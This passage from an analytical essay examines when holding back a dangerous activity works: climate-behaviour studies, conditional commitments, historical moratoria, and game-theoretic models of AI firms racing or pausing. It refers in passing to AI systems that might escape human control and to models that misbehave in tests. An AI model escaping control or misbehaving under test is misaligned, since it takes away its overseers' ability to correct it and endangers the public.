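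So participants cared less about hypocrisy than about what the organiser really thought, which they normally inferred from his conduct. Kraft-Todd and colleagues compare this to watching somebody eat a wild mushroom, which is better evidence that it is safe than hearing him say so. The effect also appeared, more weakly, for behaviours such as wearing a mask when ill and buying carbon offsets for flights.

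This supports Hourdequin's claim that restraint shows sincerity, but it is limited evidence about restraint in general. Many households that install panels save money within a few years, so neighbours also learn from an organiser's panels that they would benefit themselves. A commuter who gives up an hour a day to take the bus shows that she is serious about the climate, but she also shows how much time the bus takes, so her neighbours might believe her completely and still keep driving.

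Restraint that reveals a danger may be more persuasive. If a laboratory gives up profitable work because it believes an accident would kill everyone, including its own staff, a rival that trusts the laboratory's judgement learns that its own work may be dangerous too, and might then prefer to stop as well. This will not happen if the rival suspects the laboratory of stopping for publicity, so giving up something of little value is weak evidence of danger.

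### Private effort and support for laws

Restraint could also backfire by making people feel they have done enough. Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*, ran survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan. He asked some of them to report what they had done to save energy after the Fukushima nuclear disaster, and they were then less likely to support a carbon tax. The effect was larger among people who had done more. Those asked to report their actions seemed to see individual action as more important relative to regulation, and the problem as less urgent.

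*Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) reports a similar result among owners of small rural properties in New Zealand, some of whom read a message about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste. According to Landcare Research, 1,846 people took part, and the message lowered support for climate policy in agriculture. It was less likely to lower support for policies to protect wildlife, which suggests that people treated their own climate efforts as a substitute for climate policy in particular.

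But *Moderating spillover*, a study of Americans' attitudes by Sparkman, Attari and Weber, found that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for policy and can increase it. Support fell only under particular conditions, one of which was that the policy seemed to put its costs on individuals instead of industry. This could help reconcile the results, because a carbon tax can easily look like a charge on households that have already made an effort.

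Even a small effect could matter. Suppose a campaign persuades 1,000 people to cut their emissions by half a tonne each, saving 500 tonnes, but lowers the chance of a law that would save ten million tonnes by one in 10,000. That lower chance means an average loss of 1,000 tonnes, so the campaign adds a net 500 tonnes on average. Nobody has measured how much such a campaign changes a law's chances, and a change in survey answers a few minutes after a reminder may not last until an election.

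Still, the evidence is a good reason not to present private cuts as the solution. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi 2021) recommends describing them as steps towards the larger goal of limiting climate change. The evidence also supports Johnson's worry that personal restraint can distract from collective agreements, though this applies more to people who are privately satisfied with their own restraint than to a campaigner who asks for a law whenever she explains why she takes the bus.

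### Promises that depend on other promises

An actor who fears that others will exploit her restraint can make a conditional commitment, which is a promise to hold back if they do too. AI companies have made several. Such a commitment avoids the weakness that Hoel identified, because a country that has promised to cut emissions only if others do has conceded nothing if the talks fail, but the wording matters a great deal.

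Suppose two rival laboratories each promise to stop once the other has stopped. Even if both are sincere and keep their word, neither will ever stop, because each is waiting for the other to stop first. Schwenkenbecher describes a similar case in which two hikers are each ready to lift a fallen tree if the other starts. Changing the promise to "I will stop if you do" isn't enough, because both laboratories would be keeping it whether they both stopped or both continued.

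Two laboratories can solve this problem by making each one's duty to stop depend on the other's commitment and having both duties begin together. They could sign a document that requires both to stop on 1 March if both have signed by 1 February. Signing first is then safe, because if the other never signs, the first signer is free to continue and has lost only what it put into preparing.

When there are more than two actors, they must also decide how many have to sign before the agreement binds anyone. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, took effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including enough industrialised countries to account for at least 55 percent of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The threshold matters in the ten-actor prisoner's dilemma because everyone ends with a payoff of −7 if there is no agreement.

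| Signatures needed | Result for each signer | Result for each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −7 | −4 |
| 4 | −6 | −3 |
| 7 | −3 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | none |

An actor who signs can't end up worse off than without an agreement if the threshold is at least three and the signers keep their word. At a threshold of ten, nobody can free ride, because one refusal cancels the agreement. Each actor gets 0 if everyone signs and −7 if anyone refuses, so each has good reason to sign.

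The signers might not abandon the agreement if too few actors join. If nine have signed and the tenth refuses, the nine would each get −1 by refraining without her, which is far better than the −7 they would get by giving up. If she expects them to refrain anyway, she will refuse and get 2. A threshold of four is more credible, since three signers gain nothing by refraining on their own, but it leaves six actors outside. A demanding threshold therefore works best when the signers have some reason to abandon the agreement if the threshold isn't met, such as a law that lets them restrain their own companies only if the others do the same.

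In the assurance game, the threshold has to be all ten actors. The threat to abandon the agreement if one refuses is easy to believe, because the others would then have no reason to hold back. A conditional commitment is especially useful here because it removes the risk of holding back in vain.

Conditional promises lose much of their effect when the conditions are vague. Australia promised to cut emissions by 25 percent if the world reached an ambitious agreement, which left room to argue about what counted as ambitious. A promise to pause if "all serious competitors" pause is also too vague until somebody lists the competitors and specifies what they would have to stop doing. A conditional promise also protects no one until others meet the condition. In the meantime, an actor could reduce the danger by making the easy cuts at once and attaching conditions only to the harder ones.

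Each party also has to be able to check on the others. In the assurance game, inspections only need to reassure the parties, but in the prisoner's dilemma they have to deter cheating. Suppose all ten actors have agreed to hold back and face the same choice every year. An actor who cheats secretly gets 2 a year instead of 0. If the others find out after a year and all go back to the activity, the cheat then gets −7 a year, so cheating was a mistake. If they take ten years to find out, the cheat has gained 20 and ends up worse off only if the agreement would otherwise have lasted at least three more years. Where a single violation can do all the harm at once, discovering it afterwards is too late, so inspectors have to look for preparations, such as equipment purchases, while there is still time to stop them.

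## What followed when some stopped first: weapons and hazardous biology

Governments and scientists have sometimes stopped a dangerous activity before any binding agreement required them to, and historians can often tell what their rivals did next. Four well-known cases concern nuclear tests, biological weapons, recombinant DNA and mirror-image bacteria. We can ask of each who stopped, on what conditions, what they gave up, how others responded and whether a binding rule followed. The cases help show how restraint succeeds or fails, but not how often it works, because people tend to forget appeals that nobody heeded.

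### The nuclear test moratorium

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested nuclear weapons in the open air, and the fallout drifted across borders. According to a chronology in TIME, the three agreed in August 1958 to negotiate an end to testing, and talks opened in Geneva in October. They also stopped testing while they talked, a moratorium that the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* dates from November 1958 to September 1961.

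No treaty required the moratorium on nuclear testing, and Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* calls it informal. It was in effect a loose conditional commitment. Refraining was easy at first because both superpowers had just finished large series of tests. It got harder as weapons designers came up with devices they couldn't test, and *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes the pressure on Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy to end the moratorium.

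Meanwhile the negotiators could not agree on how to detect cheating. The Americans wanted inspections because an underground explosion can look like a small earthquake on a distant seismograph. According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, the Soviet government wanted a treaty first and arrangements for checking it later. Even if it never meant to cheat, it had a reason to keep inspectors out. The JFK Library explains that the Soviet government had vastly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons it could deliver, and inspectors might have found out.

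France, which had made no promise to refrain from testing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The moratorium lasted until September 1, 1961, when the Soviet Union suddenly started a long series of tests, less than three weeks after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. The Soviet Union had said in 1959 that it would not test unless the Western powers did, and it could point out that France was one of them. That October it set off two bombs that American officials estimated at 30 and 50 megatons. A series like this takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have begun preparing while it was still keeping to the moratorium.

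Kennedy appealed to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and when that failed he ordered underground tests to resume. The first took place about two weeks after the Soviet Union had started testing again, and the next year the United States was also testing over the Pacific. A country that keeps a moratorium in good faith can therefore lose some time when its rival breaks it, but in this case the loss was short because the United States had kept its laboratories and its bombs.

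The three countries signed a binding treaty in Moscow in August 1963. It prohibits tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in outer space but permits them underground, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016). Allowing underground tests avoided the dispute about inspections, because countries could detect the forbidden tests from a distance. In February 1960, the United States had proposed starting with an atmospheric ban, but TIME reports that the Soviet Union refused. Two months before the signing, Kennedy had announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not.

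It is hard to say how much the moratorium contributed to the treaty. It gave negotiators three years to work on detection methods. But Atomic Archive attributes the final push to public alarm about fallout after testing resumed, which would mean that the end of the moratorium contributed more than the moratorium itself. The treaty also required fairly little of the superpowers, which moved their tests underground and went on developing weapons for decades. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the open air.

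Still, this is the only one of the four cases in which rivals gave up something they both valued highly, and they did so for almost three years without a signed agreement.

### The renunciation of biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and confine its biological research to defence, such as immunization. The Defense Department would work out how to dispose of the existing stocks. Nixon did not make any of this depend on what the Soviet Union did, and the State Department's published history of the period describes the decision as unilateral.

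The United States lost little by giving up germ weapons. They are unreliable, because germs act slowly and the wind can carry them back to the attacker, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter anyone who might use germs against it. A powerful state also had reason to discourage a weapon that poorer states might be able to afford. The United States also had something to gain diplomatically. In a letter summarised in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, the American representative at the United Nations warned that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the government didn't settle its position.

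On the same occasion, Nixon promised only that the United States would not use chemical weapons first, and the country kept its stocks. Armed forces thought these weapons more useful than biological ones. Nixon faced the same rival in both cases, but he fully gave up biological weapons because he could easily do without them.

Nixon's announcement helped produce a binding rule. The United States could hardly have supported a ban on a programme it was still running. Once it had stopped, it backed a British draft convention, as the Meselson Archive's *Nixon Decisions 1969-1970* documents. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons. The Soviet Union signed the convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975.

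The Soviet Union then secretly continued and enlarged its own programme. Two biosecurity specialists writing in Think Global Health cite this and a secret South African programme in the 1980s as evidence that a ban does not stop every state. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992.

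The convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Inspection would have been difficult anyway, since a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can use much the same equipment to grow them for weapons. The Soviet government also couldn't be sure that the Americans had stopped, and a suspicious official in Moscow might have taken Nixon's announcement for a trick.

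The record doesn't establish that American restraint encouraged the Soviet programme in the way that one country's emissions cut can encourage another to emit more. The Soviet programme began before Nixon's announcement, and nobody knows how large it would have become if the Americans had carried on. The case does show that a unilateral step can lead to a treaty without changing what the main rival does. The United States could tolerate being cheated because it had given up little. Cheating would have been much more dangerous for a state that had renounced its most important weapon.

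### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy the result. The biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues had joined the DNA of a monkey virus to bacterial genes, and other researchers worried that a bacterium carrying such DNA might infect people. In April 1974 Berg met a small group of scientists at MIT, and that July they published an open letter. According to TIME's *DOOMSDAY*, they asked all researchers to put off the experiments they thought most dangerous, which were those with animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Scientists had last tried to police themselves in this way in 1939, when some physicists asked colleagues not to publish findings that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. That attempt soon faltered because a French team published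 its results anyway.

Berg's group admitted that it was judging potential risks, with little experimental evidence that they were real. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed".

Several things made this easier than stopping an arms race. Only a small number of laboratories could do the work, and their members knew one another. Scientists get credit by publishing, so anyone who broke the moratorium would have had to either hide the result or reveal the breach. The pause was also meant to last only until an international meeting could consider the hazards. That meeting took place at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, only seven months after the letter appeared. Other recombinant DNA work could continue in the meantime.

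About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers and journalists. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments, and that a few experiments should wait. The precautions were both physical, such as sealed cabinets, and biological, such as weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biomedical research, turned this scheme into guidelines and made its grants conditional on following them. It relaxed the guidelines over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

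The guidelines bound only those who took public money, and private investment was coming. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how one early experiment alarmed scientists and attracted entrepreneurs. Genentech, the first well-known company to use the technique, was founded in 1976. If the letter had appeared five years later, companies with investors to satisfy might not have waited.

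The case is good evidence that specialists can agree to a short, well-defined pause while someone writes rules. It is much weaker evidence that they would give up a valuable technique permanently, because Berg and his colleagues never intended to do that. The meeting's statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), stresses how much the methods could contribute to basic biochemistry. Scientists who hoped to use those methods for the rest of their careers paused for a few months, and in return they reassured the public and had a large part in writing their own rules.

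### The warning about mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. Chemists can make some mirror-image molecules, which are useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Some biologists hoped to build a whole bacterium out of them.

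In December 2024, thirty-eight scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They argued that immune systems, which recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, might fail to detect such a bacterium in people, animals and plants. Viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect it either. It could then spread through many ecosystems and cause fatal infections, and drugs and engineered crops could protect at most a fraction of what was at risk. Designing the bacterium to depend on a laboratory nutrient would not be enough, since others could remove that safeguard once they knew how to build the organism.

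Two of the signatories, Kate Adamala and John Glass, describe in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* how they had begun work on a mirror cell before they called for a stop. Two other signatories wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror life had halted. After a meeting at Asilomar that February, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks.

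Unlike the test moratorium, which depended on what rivals did, this restraint depends on evidence. The condition may be almost impossible to meet. British officials and experts who discussed mirror life in January 2025 noted that many of the risks will remain unclear unless somebody creates it, a remark quoted in *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*. Researchers can test how immune cells respond to single mirror molecules, as Adamala and colleagues recommend, but this would settle only part of the question.

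Refraining from building mirror bacteria has required little sacrifice so far. Adamala and colleagues thought the ability to build one was at least a decade away, and they saw few benefits that scientists couldn't get by other means. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror life with nuclear weapons, which already existed when scientists raised the alarm and gave their owners a strategic advantage. A mirror bacterium would bring almost no benefit, so a well-informed government, unlike an actor in an assurance game, has no reason to copy a rival that tries to make one. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, therefore advise the United States to commit itself not to build mirror life even if it suspects others of doing so. They worry about people who reject the warning, think they can contain the organism, or imagine they could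 control it as a weapon.

Formal rules have begun to follow. In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* barred federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. A scientist who fails to recognise and report such work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Institutions that receive this funding must also report any privately funded work of this kind, but according to the policy, stopping it altogether would take a new law. There is no binding global ban, but The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* lists further steps, including a call from UNESCO's bioethics committee for a worldwide precautionary moratorium and a meeting in Singapore in September 2026 to work on recommendations.

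The American policy may make such a ban harder to reach because it bars federal agencies from funding life sciences research in "countries of concern", a list that will probably include China. Kalra and colleagues think preventing mirror life depends above all on open scientific cooperation with China.

Scientists disagree mainly about how early to stop. Adamala and colleagues would prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but they want no new limits on most work with mirror molecules. Ting Zhu, who makes such molecules at Westlake University in China, considers mirror organisms far beyond present science. In an MIT Technology Review article, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, he and others argue that a broad moratorium on early-stage research would be premature. Some speakers at a National Academies workshop in 2026 likewise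 thought it too soon to settle on measures to reduce the risk. Stopping earlier is safer but would begin to interfere with useful medicine, while waiting until the last step gives up almost nothing but leaves work that might be quick to finish.

So this restraint has not yet been tested by a strong temptation, and it could become harder to maintain as the technology improves. BBC Science Focus quotes a finding by the United Nations' scientific advisers that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and allow a wider range of people to attempt it. The Straits Times article adds that powerful AI could shorten the time available.

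### What the more successful cases had in common

| Case | Who stopped | Condition | What they gave up | What others did | Rule that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | The three nuclear powers | Rivals also refrain | Little at first, then more | France tested; the Soviet Union resumed after three years | 1963 treaty, with underground tests exempt |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | The United States | None | A weapon of doubtful value | The Soviet Union continued in secret | 1972 convention, without inspections |
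| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Molecular biologists | Until a meeting on the hazards | Several months of some experiments | No known breach | 1976 guidelines tied to public grants |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Researchers in the field | Until evidence of safety | A distant goal | No known project continues | American funding ban; nothing binding worldwide |

The pause on recombinant DNA, which came closest to complete success, had several advantages. Few laboratories were involved, their work eventually became public, the delay was short, and a funder was ready to write rules. Each of the weapons cases lacked at least one of these.

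Having few parties that needed to refrain helped, but it was not enough. Only two countries mattered much to the test moratorium, and it still failed when one of them decided it had more to gain from testing. The count also has to include everyone capable of the activity. That is why France complicated the negotiations in 1960, and why cheaper methods would make restraint on mirror life harder.

Whether a rule held depended most clearly on whether outsiders could see violations. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the test ban and the Biological Weapons Convention within nine years of each other. They moved their nuclear tests underground, as the test ban allowed, because other countries would have detected an explosion in the atmosphere. But the Soviet Union violated the biological convention on a huge scale, in fermentation plants that outsiders couldn't see into. Requiring inspections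 might not have saved the convention, because the Soviet Union might then have refused to sign. Negotiators who can't get inspections may do better to ban whatever they can observe from outside, even if that leaves out part of the danger.

How much the actors gave up is the hardest feature of these cases to interpret. People stop more readily when they give up little by it, but their rivals then have little reason to continue either, so the rivals' restraint is weak evidence that they were following an example. Biologists elsewhere may have dropped mirror bacteria because Adamala and Glass did, or because they read the same technical report and drew the same conclusion. Better evidence would be a case in which one actor gave up something valuable and a rival then gave it up because the first had. None of the four cases quite fits. The test moratorium comes closest, but the two sides stopped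 together. The experiments on leadership described earlier give only modest grounds for expecting others to follow.

The last advantage was a body that could turn restraint into rules before the restraint wore off. The National Institutes of Health did this within two years of Berg's letter, and it had leverage over scientists who might have preferred to continue, because most of them depended on grants. The Security Council had no such leverage over the Soviet Union. For mirror bacteria, American agencies now have the same power over federally funded scientists that the institutes had in 1976, but a laboratory with a rich private backer, or one in a country without such a rule, could still go ahead without breaking any law written to prevent it.

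## How a technology firm's choice differs from an individual's emissions

Most of the arguments about holding back when others don't were first made about people who drive, fly or keep animals on a common pasture. They rely on facts that may not be true of a company. For example, Johnson assumed there were so many users that nobody could expect enough of the others to hold back too, but only a handful of firms build the most advanced AI systems. The table compares a commuter with one of five leading firms whose systems might escape human control.

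| Feature | The commuter | One of five leading AI firms |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Billions | About five, with others some months behind |
| Share of the total risk | Less than one part in ten billion | Perhaps a fifth |
| Chance of causing a catastrophe alone | Practically none | Real, though estimates vary widely |
| Ease of replacement | Others burn some of the fuel she saves | Rivals can take over customers, staff and chips |
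| Visibility to rivals | Neighbours may notice how she travels | Rivals see new products at once, but not internal models |
| Influence over law | A vote and some letters | Direct access to heads of government |
| Duties to shareholders | None | Directors answer to investors |

The firm's share of the risk gives it a strong reason to hold back. Suppose each of the five firms has an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance that at least one does is 9.6 percent. If one firm stops and the others don't react, that chance falls to 7.8 percent. No commuter could reduce climate risk by nearly that much by taking the bus. But a firm's rivals probably will react, so the firm gives up more by holding back than the commuter does.

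### The cost of stopping alone

A commuter who takes the bus to cut her emissions gives up an hour a day whether or not her neighbours do the same, but a technology firm's loss from holding back depends on whether its rivals hold back too. If five competing firms all delay their next model by a year, each loses a year's income from that model but keeps its customers and market position. A firm that delays alone also loses customers, researchers and investors to the other four, and may never get them back.

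In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government to make them. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to increase its capability, from not at all to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research, rises at a fixed rate that is slower than full speed. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

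If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing at full speed regardless is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does. In between, racing and keeping pace with the threshold are both stable, as in an assurance game. In one example from this middle range, two firms that start level at the threshold would each get 0.4 per unit of current profit by keeping pace with it and about 0.345 by racing, so slowing down together would make both 16 percent better off. But a firm with a small lead that slows down alone until a determined rival catches up gets 0.3396, which is 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it would have got by racing.

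The cooperative outcome also requires the leader to give up its lead, because it waits for the follower to catch up before the two proceed together. A company that wants everyone to slow down while it stays ahead is asking for a different and less stable arrangement.

### Murphy's limit and lost profits

This difference in cost matters if restraint is a form of aid, because under Murphy's principle no actor has to give up more than it would if everyone complied. Suppose that under full compliance each of the five firms would delay for twelve months. Each month of delay costs a firm 1 unit in postponed sales, plus half a unit for each rival that carries on and takes some of its customers. We can leave aside any other losses that rivals' recklessness might cause it. Full compliance would therefore cost each firm 12 units.

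| Rivals that also delay | Loss per month of delay | Longest delay the limit allows Murphy to require |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 12 months |
| 3 | 1.5 | 8 months |
| 2 | 2 | 6 months |
| 1 | 2.5 | 4.8 months |
| 0 | 3 | 4 months |

If the commuter's fair share is 220 hours a year on the bus, she can still ride for those hours and save the same fuel when all her neighbours drive. But the firm's 12 units buy only a third as much delay when no rival joins it. Murphy's principle therefore requires the least restraint of a firm when its rivals are most reckless. It might not require any delay, since the firm must spend its 12 units wherever they do the most good. If safety researchers need at least six months to learn anything useful, a firm with fewer than two partners should spend the money on their research instead.

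But lost profit probably doesn't count as a sacrifice in Murphy's sense. His limit concerns how well off people are, and a company has no well-being apart from that of the people connected with it. When customers move to a rival, an investor who owns shares in both companies loses little. Many investors are also rich enough to be far above the limit. Employees who lose their jobs have a better claim that their loss counts as a sacrifice.

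Losing market rank is an even weaker excuse for not refraining, because only one firm can be first and none would have been guaranteed that place even if all had complied. A firm's leaders may say they need the lead to influence how others develop AI. If they would use that influence well, losing it would harm the public, but that harm is part of the replacement argument rather than a sacrifice that excuses the firm.

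Directors might also appeal to their duties to shareholders. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies considering a joint slowdown, lists these duties among the legal risks. American courts usually defer to directors about what is good for a company, and directors could fairly easily defend a delay meant to avoid a disaster that would destroy the company. Some AI companies, including Anthropic, are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Investors can't authorise a company to endanger other people, just as a passenger in a hurry can't authorise a taxi driver to speed past a school.

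A firm that runs a real risk of causing a catastrophe can't appeal to Murphy's limit, because the limit doesn't cover the duty not to endanger people.

### One of five and one of billions

Johnson's doubt that enough others would join in is much less plausible for a firm with four serious rivals. If success requires everyone to join and each of the others is 80 percent likely to do so, the chance that all of them join is 41 percent with four others and about one in five billion with a hundred.

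A firm can also ask its rivals whether they will also hold back. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on September 12, 2026. An opinion article in The New Indian Express points out that the endorsements required no sacrifice, since none of them named a rate. Even so, each laboratory could learn its main rivals' stated positions within a day, which a driver could not do with everyone else on the road.

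Johnson's other worry, that other herders' animals would eat the grass one herder saved, applies better to firms than to drivers. Suppose the leading firm is three months ahead of the second and six months ahead of the third. If the leader stops for a year, the second firm catches up after three months and carries on, so the world's most advanced system arrives only three months later than it otherwise would have. If the first two stop together, the delay is six months. A firm that pauses alone can therefore delay the most advanced system by no more than its lead, and by less if the second firm speeds up in response. The value of a three-month delay depends on how people use it. They might have time to test a model properly, but could hardly pass a law.

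A leading firm also has a heavier duty than the commuter to promote a binding agreement. On Kahn's view, campaigning is a precaution, and people who contribute more to a danger should take more precautions. The firm knows facts that lawmakers need, such as how often its models misbehave in tests, and it has far more influence than the commuter. The New Indian Express reports that in August 2026 the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI stopped a proposal for an industry self-regulator with three phone calls to the president. People who can stop a rule that easily can't claim that their support for one would make no difference.

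However, firms can use the same influence to write rules that suit them. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. A rule requiring expensive certificates for any model with dangerous capabilities might be a good one, but it could also stop smaller companies from catching up. A firm could test whether it is campaigning for safety or for its own position by asking whether it would support the same rule if it were in fifth place.

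### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask what would make competing companies more likely to develop AI responsibly. Each of two companies can cooperate by investing enough in safety, or defect by cutting corners. Its decision depends on p, the probability that the other will cooperate, and on four payoffs:

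- *a* if both cooperate
- *b* if it cooperates and the other defects
- *c* if it defects and the other cooperates
- *d* if both defect

A company does better on average by cooperating if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Askell and colleagues name five factors that make this more likely, one for each quantity.

| Factor | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | Each company lets outsiders check its precautions |
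| Shared upside | a rises | Customers pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | b rises | A company that is careful alone loses few customers |
| Low advantage | c falls | A company that cuts corners loses business or pays a fine |
| Shared downside | d falls | Both companies expect an accident if neither is careful |

Suppose two rival companies each choose whether to be careful or cut corners on safety. Each gets a = 6 if both are careful and d = 0 if both cut corners. If only one is careful, it gets b = −4 and its rival gets c = 8. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each company does better by cutting corners, even if it is certain the other will be careful. If customers start to leave a company that is less safe than its rival, c might fall to 4, and a company then does better by being careful if it is more than two-thirds sure the other will be too. If governments also give careful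 companies contracts that raise b to −1, it need only be more than one-third sure. And if the companies come to expect an accident when both cut corners, so that d falls to −2, each does better by being careful whatever the other does.

A close race makes cooperation harder, because cutting corners is more likely to let a company overtake its rival. But Askell and colleagues admit that being first may be worth less than companies think. Later entrants can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes, and know more about what regulators will require. A company that believes it must release a model this month or lose the market could therefore be overestimating what it would lose by waiting.

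Drug companies gain a lot by being first, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. The most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products. Liability is less help against the worst disasters, since a company can't pay out more than it has. Voluntary safety schemes have a mixed record. Experts generally consider the American nuclear industry's inspection body more successful than a similar programme in the chemical industry, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose penalties.

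### Models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is both the chance of avoiding a catastrophe if that team wins and the amount of capability it gives up to be careful. The team with the most capability left wins.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and losing is as bad as a catastrophe. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.3, the other team could overtake it by taking few precautions. So the leader chooses 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. Now suppose that losing safely is worth half as much as winning. The leader can then choose 0.6, because the other team would have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to overtake. Overtaking would give that team a 30 percent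 chance of an outcome worth 1, which is no better than the 60 percent chance of an outcome worth 0.5 that it gets by losing. The risk of catastrophe falls to 40 percent only because the teams mind losing less.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) simplify the choice and allow a catastrophe to be much worse than defeat. Most of them work at KU Leuven, and two are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their model has two states, each of which either races or pauses to make its system as safe as possible. If a state that races wins, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses may still win eventually, and then there is no catastrophe.

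The model has four variables: the leader's advantage in capability, how much better it is to win than to lose, how harmful a catastrophe would be, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. Different values lead to four outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, both prefer to pause if the other does, but each races if it expects the other to. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, both pause.

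The paper's formulas give the following results when uncertainty is low and only the winner gains anything. A safe win is worth 1, so a catastrophe with a harm of 5 is five times as bad as a safe win is good.

| Cost of catastrophe | Evenly matched states | Leader 90 percent likely to win if both race |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 2 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
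| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

If two states are evenly matched, racing while the other pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. But with a cost of 2, the added risk of catastrophe lowers its average payoff to 0.45, below the 0.5 it would get by pausing too. If the other state races, pausing would cut the first state's chance of winning to 18 percent, so it races as well.

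The New Indian Express article applies this model to Amodei's proposal that American companies slow down while export controls keep advanced chips from China. It places the proposal in Subversion because the proposal assumes that China will keep racing. A larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause but the laggard less willing. When the leader's chance of winning rises from 50 to 90 percent, the harm a catastrophe must threaten before the leader would pause while its rival races falls from 8.9 to 1. The harm needed for the laggard to join the pause rises from 1.6 to 3.7, because a laggard that expects to lose has more to gain by racing. Convincing China that the danger is real would therefore help bring it into a pause, which export controls can't do.

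Roussel and colleagues modelled states, and firms might behave worse. A company whose directors count only money can lose no more than the company is worth, so a catastrophe is no worse for it than total defeat by a rival. In the model, evenly matched firms of this kind are in Preemption if only the winner gains anything. They would reach Trust or Safe Harmony only if their directors also counted the lives at stake, including their own. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms that care only about profit may slow down, because they compete for a continuing income rather than a single prize, and a disaster would end that income.

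*Racing to the Precipice* and Fudenberg and Koh's model also reach opposite conclusions about whether firms should see each other's progress. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that knowing more about a rival can increase the danger. In its model, each team chooses its safety level once, so it can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to what they see, so a firm that breaks a slowdown soon loses its advantage. The longer its progress stays hidden before it releases a product, the more attractive cheating becomes. With the numbers from Fudenberg and Koh's earlier example and a constant risk above the threshold, a firm that cheats gets about 0.345 if its rival notices at once and nearly 0.417 if the rival takes very long to notice. Keeping to the slowdown gives it 0.4. Real firms make many decisions over several years, so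 openness about internal models is probably safer than secrecy once they have agreed to slow down. Before that, news that a rival is close behind could make them hurry.

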